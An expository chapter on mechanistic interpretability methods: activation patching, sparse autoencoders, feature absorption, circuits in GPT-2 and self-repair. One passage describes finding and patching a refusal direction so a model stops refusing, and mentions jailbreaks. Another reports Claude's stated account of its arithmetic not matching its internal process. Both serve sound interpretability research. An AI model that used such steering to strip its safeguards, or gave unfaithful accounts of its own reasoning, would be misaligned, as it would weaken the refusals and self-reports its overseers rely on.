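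Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing a layer's neuron activations along one direction, so it can work through a normally inactive pathway whether or not the layer stores the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact, though it still serves its purpose of altering the model.

The results show that finding a fact and finding a good place to change it are different tasks, and that success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. They do not show that causal tracing is wrong about where facts are.

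### Activations that no input produces

Unit 2 in the copying network was at 2 after the patch, although no input ever moves it from 0. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigate how often interventions produce activations that the model would never produce on its own. Suppose that all of a network's natural activations lie inside or on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so no real run produces that combination even though each coordinate came from one. It therefore isn't enough to apply the matching condition from the worm experiments to one value at a time.

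Grant and colleagues found departures like this with three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. Many of these departures may be harmless. The output stays the same if later layers ignore the direction in which an activation has moved, or if they respond only to whether a value is positive or negative and the move doesn't change its sign.

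Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful departure with a small network that labels an input A if any of three units is active. No natural input activates the third unit. They take two inputs that the network labels B and patch their activations by adding the average difference in activation between A inputs and B inputs. The patch appears to work, because the network now labels both inputs A. But for one of them, only the third unit is active, so the network produces the label through a mechanism it never uses on natural inputs. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and an unrelated label, C, in others. A researcher who tested only the first set of contexts would miss the C label.

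To address this, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search for a direction. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from a target, which is the average of real activations that have the values the patch aims to produce. For example, if a patch should make the model treat Tom as the first name, the target would come from sentences where Tom does come first. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a light penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, directions trained with a version of the penalty also worked better on a set of classes left out of training.

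The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and Grant and colleagues say that a small departure can still activate a hidden route. An average of real activations can also be unnatural. In their example, the point halfway between the two natural A inputs activates none of the three units, so the network doesn't label it A.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability evidence using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal claims. Each rung supports claims that the one below it doesn't. Their example is a model that refuses some requests.

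- Observational evidence: a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal.
- Interventional evidence: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the average effect on the prompts that researchers tested. It doesn't show that they have found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get round a model's refusals.
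- Counterfactual evidence: on one particular prompt that got a harmful answer, a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse. This supports a claim about that prompt, but not about others.

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching on the interventional rung. Patching can show that changing a component is enough to change the output, but changing other components might have the same effect, and the model might not need this one. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. This estimate is rough because it depends on what verbs such as "encodes" are taken to claim, and they accept that some of these words may just be habits of the field.

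They consider counterfactual claims very hard to establish, which seems too pessimistic for some claims about networks. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a change to the activations and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments on the same day. The hard part is deciding which change counts as altering only refusal. For that, researchers need to know what the activations represent, which the ladder doesn't cover because it ranks only evidence about causes.

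### Refusal or harm?

Suppose researchers find a direction in the residual stream, patch the activations along it from harmless requests into harmful ones, and the model stops refusing. They should check that this effect isn't an artifact of the patching or the search before asking what the direction represents. Patching from one harmful request into another should leave the refusal in place. Moving the activations equally far along random directions should do little, and the search that found the direction should fail in a network with random weights. The patched activations should also resemble those from real prompts, and the effect should hold for kinds of requests not used in the search.

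A direction could pass all of these checks and represent either that the request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse. The two usually occur together, so the researchers need prompts that separate them. For example, a bank's chatbot instructed to discuss only banking will refuse a harmless question about cooking pasta. The direction's value on that question should be high if it represents refusal and low if it represents harm.

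That comparison is only observational, so the researchers also need an intervention for which the two interpretations predict different mistakes. They could ask the model whether a question about pasta is harmful and patch in the direction's value from a request for help with a poisoning. The model should answer that the pasta question is harmful if the direction represents harm, and decline to answer if it represents refusal. The original experiment couldn't distinguish these possibilities because it measured only whether the model refused.

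## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

Researchers who test whether a direction represents refusal or harm have already picked out that direction. If they had picked a single neuron, a larger set of directions or a piece of the network's weights instead, they might have reached a different account of what the model represents. Unlike the attention heads, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was not designed by engineers. Claude's activity can be divided up in many ways, so researchers need a reason to treat this feature as a real part of the model.

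### Single neurons

Neuroscientists first looked for contents in single neurons, and some proposed that a particular neuron might stand for a whole object, such as a face. Later work turned to population coding, in which many neurons carry a content jointly. Hu and colleagues describe a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Mattia Rigotti and others left out the neurons that individually responded to some aspect of a task and could still decode that aspect from the rest.

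Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let *f* be 1 when a text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let *g* be 1 when it mentions a dog. A network could give each content its own neuron, or it could mix them:

neuron 1 = (*f* − *g*)/√2

neuron 2 = (*f* + *g*)/√2

Neither neuron is selective for French, because both also respond to dogs. But their sum is √2·*f*, which depends only on French. The mixing is a rotation by 45 degrees. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that such a rotation loses no information and leaves the directions for the two contents at right angles. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated things just because their directions aren't aligned with individual neurons.

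A selective neuron can also matter less than it seems to. According to Hu and colleagues, Ari Morcos and others found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance to an artificial network's performance. But in 2020 David Bau and others found units that had clear visual meanings, and manipulating them changed what the network did. Some neurons may well be good units of analysis, but researchers can't assume that any particular one is.

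### Directions and superposition

In the rotated example, French has a direction but no neuron of its own. The linear representation hypothesis extends this to contents in general. It holds that an activation *h* is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its content is present in the input *x*:

*h*(*x*) ≈ ρ₁(*x*)*w*₁ + ρ₂(*x*)*w*₂ + … + ρₙ(*x*)*w*ₙ

Here ρ₁(*x*) might measure whether the text is French, and *w*₁ would be the direction for French.

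A space with a thousand dimensions can hold only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more contents than that. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more contents than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, because reading one content also picks up a little of the others. The interference is tolerable if most contents are absent from most inputs.

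Shi and colleagues give an example in which two contents share a single number, *h* = *f* − *g*. A value of 1 means the text is French, −1 means it mentions a dog, and 0 means neither. This reading is wrong only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two cancel out. If each content independently appears in 1 percent of texts, this happens in one text in 10,000. A decoder that treats positive values as French and negative values as dogs then recovers about 99 percent of the variance in each content. A linear decoder recovers only 50 percent, however rare the contents are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on content that the network encodes almost perfectly, so a low score is weak evidence that the content is missing.

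Three contents can share a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the content exactly. But when all three are equally present, their vectors add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

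Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but it doesn't determine which directions researchers should look at. When there are more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

A sparse autoencoder chooses among these sums by preferring those with few active terms. It computes a list of feature activations *z* from the model's activation *h*, then uses them to rebuild *h* as closely as it can:

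*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than dimensions. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero on any given input, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Neither term depends on what the model does with the activation, so researchers are assuming that the sparsest accurate description matches the model's own divisions.

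Researchers also choose the number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet ever became active.

The penalty on errors depends on how much an activation varies, regardless of how much that variation affects the model's output, so an autoencoder can use many features for variation that matters little. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that devoted 593 features to the neighbourhood of one highly variable direction, although replacing the model's value along that direction barely changed its output after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output used two features there. Conversely, a set of activation patterns called the J-space accounts for a small share of the variance but has a large effect on behaviour.

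The penalty on activity can cause feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In one early example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three, including one for letters and one for digits. Splitting may reveal finer detail that was already there, but it can also happen when there is none. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data that consisted of just two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A set of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower combined penalty than the best set of two.

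### The feature that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Google's model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent starting with the letter S. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" correctly. They call this problem "feature absorption" and showed that the penalty on activity causes it whenever one concept always occurs with another.

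Suppose *w*₁ is the model's direction for starting with S and *w*₂, at right angles to it, is its direction for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, the model's activation on it is *w*₁ + *w*₂. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs this by activating both features at 1, for a total of 2. It can reduce the total to 1 without losing accuracy by giving the "short" feature the combined direction *w*₁ + *w*₂ and switching the S feature off. If its directions must have length one, the total is about 1.41 instead.

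Chanin and colleagues checked that this had happened in Gemma. They ablated features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other. When they removed the S direction from the "short" feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer had much effect. So the model was using information about the letter S, but the autoencoder had put that information in a feature that looks as if it represents only a word.

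They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. How common it is in each autoencoder is less certain, because their measure depends on thresholds they set by hand and they tested only first letters. Still, because of absorption, a researcher who ablates the S feature and finds that the model still spells "short" can't conclude that the model can do without the information that "short" starts with S.

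### Do different autoencoders find the same features?

If features are the network's natural units, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they can't be divided into smaller ones.

To test for completeness, researchers added features from a larger autoencoder, one at a time, to a smaller one for the same layer of GPT-2. Features unlike any in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

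To test whether features are atomic, they trained another autoencoder on the features' directions. It broke the direction for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest that the penalty on activity encourages features that combine concepts. For example, six features can represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. With a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, it activates only one.

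The evidence on completeness is stronger than the evidence on atomicity. Shi and colleagues note that the second autoencoder accounted for only about 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and that the researchers didn't test the parts it found on the model's activations or by intervention. The model may use the Einstein direction as a single unit even if that direction lies close to the directions for scientists and Germany.

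Even autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature pointing within about 46 degrees of it. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

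Although these features rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied much the same subspace in each run. A subspace contains every sum of multiples of a given set of directions. A plane, for example, is a subspace that many different pairs of directions can describe. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 contents, 20 of which had directions in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

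These results don't establish that subspaces are the true units. Fewer than half of the features in GPT-2 were unstable, and the subspace for those features had an effective size of about 60 percent of the layer's dimensions. A subspace that large is far too big to stand for any one thing, and two of that size would overlap considerably by chance. The amount of instability also depends on the autoencoder. The standard version with the penalty above had almost no unstable features, though it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

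Stability helps distinguish features a model has learned from those an autoencoder can find in any network. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a feature's stability is better evidence that the model learned it than a convincing description is.

### A week in the shape of a loop

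Some concepts have a structure that one direction can't capture. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve formed a loop with the days in order.

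They then moved the activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the curve. The model's answer moved through the days between when they followed the curve, but often jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they followed the straight line. They also measured how far the model's answers strayed from the probabilities it gives to the days in normal use. This deviation, totalled over each path, averaged 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line.

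Wurgaft and colleagues ran an experiment in the opposite direction, starting with natural-looking sequences of answers and searching for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the curve more closely than a straight line did, which makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient way to draw the data. The curve's shape between the averages is still partly an assumption, because no question has an answer halfway between Monday and Tuesday.

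If the loop lay flat in a plane and later layers used only the angle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would also pass the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in order. The jumps suggest that Llama's days differ in more than two dimensions, or that later layers use more than the angle. Researchers who stop representing concepts as single directions must still choose between a plane, a larger subspace, and a curved surface (a manifold) within that subspace.

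### Dividing the weights

All of these units divide up the network's activity. Parameter decomposition divides its weights instead. One reason to try this is that when two features overlap with others, the apparent connection between them mixes the connection the network uses with interference. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

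*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each piece outputs *u* scaled by how far its input extends along *v*. Researchers train the pieces so that only a few matter on any input. The model should also give the same output when they remove any combination of the others.

The last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with 50 narrow copies and marked one copy as needed on each input. Removing the other 49 together would leave the output correct, but removing only some of them would make it wrong, because the rest would still add their own contributions.

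Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the method still used about the same number. In the attention layers, most pieces had weights in several heads. This suggests that even attention heads, which engineers built, may not be the units of computation.

However, the pieces don't fully meet the requirement. Braun and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces. The model's output had changed by 0.83 on their measure after 20 steps, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. They note that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable.

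Pieces of the weights also can't replace features as vehicles. A piece can help explain how the network produces or uses the state that represents Monday, but it can't be that state, because the weights stay fixed.

### Three views of the right unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey by Lee Sharkey and others, describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its joints. On this view, splitting, absorption and instability are faults in the tools, and better tools will find the units that are really there. The best evidence for this view would be agreement between methods that make different assumptions. The features that reappear in nearly every run are some evidence, but those runs all used the same penalties, which may be why they agree.

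Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct division. Someone studying a circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, while a cell biologist sees it as produced by a mechanism made of ion channels, and neither description is more real. Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. A division is good if it helps people to understand, predict and change the network for the purpose at hand.

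He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a related point using David Marr's levels of analysis. We can describe a cash register by what it does (add prices), how it does it (in decimal or binary), and what it is made of (gears or silicon). These descriptions can all be true because they cover different aspects of the machine. A network's states can likewise match more than one algorithm.

Pluralism explains some feature splitting well. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with capital and lowercase L, and say that one feature or two could be more useful depending on the context. Pluralism is a much weaker justification for absorption, because it is hard to think of anything we would understand better by using a feature for words starting with S that leaves out "short".

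Hu and colleagues treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They set out principles that amount to a series of questions, which researchers may have to ask more than once:

- How much does the result depend on the method of measurement?
- Is this the right unit for the behaviour in question?
- Does the network use the information that the unit carries?
- What role does the unit play, beyond having some effect?
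- How do the roles of different units depend on one another?
- What stays the same across training runs and models, and does it point to a different unit?

They recommend testing a proposed unit against the levels next to it. Someone who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it, as Rigotti's group did. Someone who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour. This advice is useful whether or not networks have natural divisions. It would be evidence of such divisions if the same units kept doing best in these tests across different behaviours, while pluralism would look more plausible if the best unit kept changing.

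### Neither too specific nor too general

To run such tests, researchers need to know what makes one unit better than another when both affect the behaviour. The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a standard in 1992, which *Proportionality* (2021) explains with a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. "Coloured" would be too general, because she wouldn't have pecked at a blue target. A cause is proportional to its effect when its description includes what made the difference and leaves out what didn't.

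Yablo held that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck in this case. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, allows that two causal claims can both be true even though one is more proportional. Woodward's view fits interpretability better. If patching a whole layer changes an answer, the layer's activity caused the change, even if patching one direction within it would have been enough.

Franklin-Hall (2016) objects in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that standards like proportionality can recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. For example, "the target had whatever makes Sophie peck" fits her behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Similarly, a language model's final score for "Monday" corresponds perfectly to the answer "Monday" but doesn't explain how the model reached it. Proportionality is therefore more useful for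 comparing units at the same place in a network than for deciding where to look.

### Neuron, direction or plane?

An invented network, tidier than Llama, reads a diary entry that mentions a day, then names the day. At one layer, two coordinates of the activation, *a* and *b*, place the seven days evenly around a circle. Monday is at (1, 0), and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round. Later layers name the day whose angle is closest to that of (*a*, *b*).

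A researcher wants to know which part of a network represents the day of the week. For each of the 42 ordered pairs of different days, the researcher copies a candidate unit's activation from a run with the first day into a run with the second, then checks whether the network now names the first day.

The neuron is the easiest candidate to find. Suppose its axis overlaps slightly with the *a* direction, so its activity is 0.2*a*. It is most active on Monday, so a list of its strongest activations would make it look like a Monday neuron. But patching it changes its value by at most 0.38, which changes *a* by 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.08. This turns the point by less than 5 degrees and never changes the answer.

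Patching the *a* direction works some of the time. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and giving it Monday's value of *a* moves it to (1, 0.43), which is at 23 degrees. This is closer to Monday than to Tuesday, so the network outputs "Monday". But the same change moves Wednesday from (−0.22, 0.97) to (1, 0.97), which is at 44 degrees, and the network outputs "Tuesday". A researcher who tested only Thursday would wrongly conclude that the direction was enough.

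| What the researcher patches | Pairs that give the intended day | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron | 0 of 42 | Almost nothing |
| The *a* direction | 14 of 42 | The answer is often a third day |
| The plane of *a* and *b* | 42 of 42 | Nothing |
| The whole activation | 42 of 42 | Everything else it carries, such as the writer's name |

The plane is the proportional choice because a single direction leaves out part of what makes the difference, and the whole activation includes things that make no difference.

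The best unit changes if the network also has to classify the day as weekend or weekday. Suppose later layers do this with a single direction that points midway between Saturday and Sunday. Both weekend days have a value of 0.90 along it, Friday and Monday have 0.22, and the other days have negative values. Patching this direction is always enough to switch the answer between "weekend" and "weekday". Patching the plane works too, but it also transfers the specific day, which is as irrelevant here as the shade of red was to Sophie.

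### Can a claim about representation still be false?

Even if the right unit depends on the question, choosing a task doesn't decide whether a claim about representation is true, as with subject number in BERT. In the invented network, the neuron doesn't represent Monday for the task of naming days, because later layers barely respond to the information it carries.

Different divisions of the same network must also agree on what an intervention will do. A sparse autoencoder might describe the circle with seven features, one for each day, so that only one needs to be active at a time. This description works as well as the plane for replacing one day with another. But someone who takes the seven features to be independent would expect an activation halfway between Monday and Wednesday to make the network split its prediction between those two days. The halfway point is at Tuesday's angle, so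 the network outputs "Tuesday". The claim that the features are independent is therefore false, even where the description is useful.

Someone can also protect a claim from a counterexample by revising the claim to fit it. They could say that the feature in Gemma represents "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", which fits the exception exactly. But the exception comes from the autoencoder's penalty on activity. Gemma's own activation on "short" still contains the S direction, and the model uses it to name the first letter.

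## What does a circuit explain when other circuits can replace it?

A network that names the day in a diary entry needs a plane that holds the day, components that write the day into that plane, and later components that turn it into an answer. Researchers usually take the circuit made up of these components to explain the model's ability, but that claim is harder to defend if the model would do nearly as well without the circuit.

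### How GPT-2 arrives at "Anna"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, their name for the task of completing sentences like "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the salt to". On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average margin was 3.56, and a margin that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

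They worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its activity with its activity on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct route from that head to the final scores. If the margin fell sharply, the head contributed directly to the answer. They then used the same test to find the heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input. Using this method, called path patching, they identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes, three of which perform most of the computation.

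- Duplicate token heads act at the second "Tom" and signal that this name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads away from "Tom".
- Name mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Anna", and raise its score.

Previous token heads and induction heads together provide a second way of detecting the repetition. Negative name movers lower the score of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes. The remaining class, backup name movers, doesn't normally supply the answer.

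The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name "Tom" and the position where it first appears, but the position has the larger effect. Wang and colleagues found this by changing the name and its position independently.

The circuit also yields a prediction about the whole model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence that mentions Anna again raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 percent, but when the added sentence mentioned Tom instead, the rate was only 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the circuit account could still have failed it.

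### Faithful, complete and minimal

Let *F*(*M*) be the average margin of the whole model and *F*(*C*) the average margin when only the circuit works normally. Wang and colleagues computed *F*(*C*) by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences that have the same structure but three unrelated names. They then judged the circuit by three standards.

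- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so the difference between *F*(*M*) and *F*(*C*) should be small.
- Completeness: circuit and model should stay close when researchers remove the same heads from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, the difference between *F*(*C* without *K*) and *F*(*M* without *K*) should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each head there should be some set *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing that head as well changes the circuit's margin.

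The circuit reproduced 87 percent of the model's margin, falling short by 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the margin by only about 1 percent.

The circuit fell short on completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Nobody can check every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a search to make the difference in performance as large as possible. Random subsets and whole classes gave small differences, but the search found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's margin. The model must therefore have ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

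A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the model by only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But when whole classes of heads were removed from both the smaller circuit and the model, the circuit did much worse.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all the name movers at once. They expected the task to fail, but the margin dropped by only 5 percent. Other heads had started to supply the name, and they added the eight most influential to the circuit. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the ablation. A researcher who had begun with this ablation would probably have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

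This is self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation and partly restore the network's output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. For the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

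Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn this backup behavior from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B shows the behavior and was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by itself.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the correct token. Its total effect is what happens to that score when researchers replace the head's output and let everything after it respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap:

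self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they removed single heads on ordinary text, across several families of models. The repair was partial on average and very uneven. For some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They think circuit findings can still hold, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when self-repair hides part of their effect. But researchers may well misjudge heads of borderline importance.

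In some cases, a value is positive because later neurons were partly cancelling the head, not because another part has taken over. If a head adds 1 to the score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

Another cause is simple rescaling. Before computing the scores, a transformer divides the final vector in the residual stream by a number *S* that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head often makes the vector shorter, so the divisor shrinks to *S*′ and all the remaining contributions grow:

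change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 percent change of scale offsets more than a third of the head's contribution, although no other component changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough indication.

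### Why "necessary and sufficient" fails

Two invented networks show how real backups affect the usual tests. Each network needs a margin of 3 to give the right answer, and each has two routes, either of which can supply it. In the backup network, route 1 adds 3 and route 2 adds whatever is still missing, which is normally nothing. In the parallel network, each route always adds 3, but the last step caps the total at 3.

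| What the researcher does | Margin in the backup network | Margin in the parallel network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Removes route 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes route 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes both | 0 | 0 |
| Removes route 1 and holds route 2 at its normal value | 0 | 3 |

Removing route 1 from the backup network doesn't change the output, even though route 1 had been producing all of it. If researchers count a part as responsible only when it is both necessary and sufficient, neither route qualifies in either network. If they require only sufficiency, both routes qualify, including the backup route, which contributed nothing while route 1 worked. The network needs at least one working route, so only the pair as a whole is necessary.

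Holding route 2 at its normal value prevents it from compensating, so the last row measures what route 1 was contributing. In the backup network, doing so also leaves both routes at zero, a state that no input produces, so researchers should check the result against a recording from the intact network. They would find route 2 at 0 in the backup network and at 3 in the parallel network.

The completeness test gives an odd result for the backup network. Route 1 alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing it leaves the circuit with a margin of 0 and the network with a margin of 3. A complete circuit has to include route 2. Including it is right for explaining why the network survives damage, but route 2 is irrelevant to how the network answered an ordinary question, because it is only a backup.

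Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. These heads look like they are only backups because Wang and colleagues used only 15 sentence templates, in which the name movers usually move the name first. An explanation of how GPT-2 copies names in general should include the backup heads from the start.

### Silencing one hemisphere, then both

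Neuroscientists have combined single and double removals to detect redundancy in the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen, neurons in its premotor cortex fire in a pattern that predicts it. Hu and colleagues describe three ways the brain could maintain this pattern: one hemisphere could maintain it locally, both could maintain it redundantly, or each could depend on the other.

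Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, briefly silenced premotor cortex in one hemisphere. This disturbed the pattern of activity there, but the pattern quickly came back. When they silenced both hemispheres, it did not. The information needed to restore the pattern therefore came from the other hemisphere. Cutting the connection between the hemispheres showed that each can also maintain the pattern alone. By itself, silencing one hemisphere would wrongly suggest that the silenced area hardly matters, and silencing both can't distinguish two redundant halves from two halves of one mechanism.

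A follow-up, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), found that this doesn't hold for every mouse. The researchers trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait, and lick left or right. Each hemisphere carried enough information about the choice for a decoder to predict the lick. In many mice, each hemisphere kept this information while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere wiped out the information in the right, but not the reverse. On average, silencing one side lowered correct choices only from 83.9 to 77.3 percent, and recovery was best where the untouched hemisphere could hold the information on its own. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left.

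Two places that carry the same information may not be backups for each other, because one may be copying the other. The same is true of two layers in a language model where probes succeed. To find out, researchers would have to remove each candidate alone and then both together. They can't try every combination, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and nearly half a million triples, so they need recordings or a first ablation to suggest which parts to combine.

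### Two routes to 95

Parallel routes can also divide a task between them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's neurons with a large set of features and traced how those features influenced one another and the answer. One route estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for totals near 92. The other handles the last digits. In it, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results point to 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

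Neither route can replace the other, so removing the last-digit route should leave an answer of roughly the right size, and removing the estimate should leave one with the right last digit. An experiment on academic citations fits this. The last-digit feature is also active there, where the model can predict a journal issue's year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

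Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same estimating and last-digit features as before, and no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process.

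This doesn't quite prove that no carrying takes place, because their method captures the model incompletely, and they say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Either way, Claude's reply is weak evidence about the circuit, because a model could give that reply whichever method it used. It is better evidence that the model as a whole can describe the schoolbook method correctly.

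### Would another search find the same circuit?

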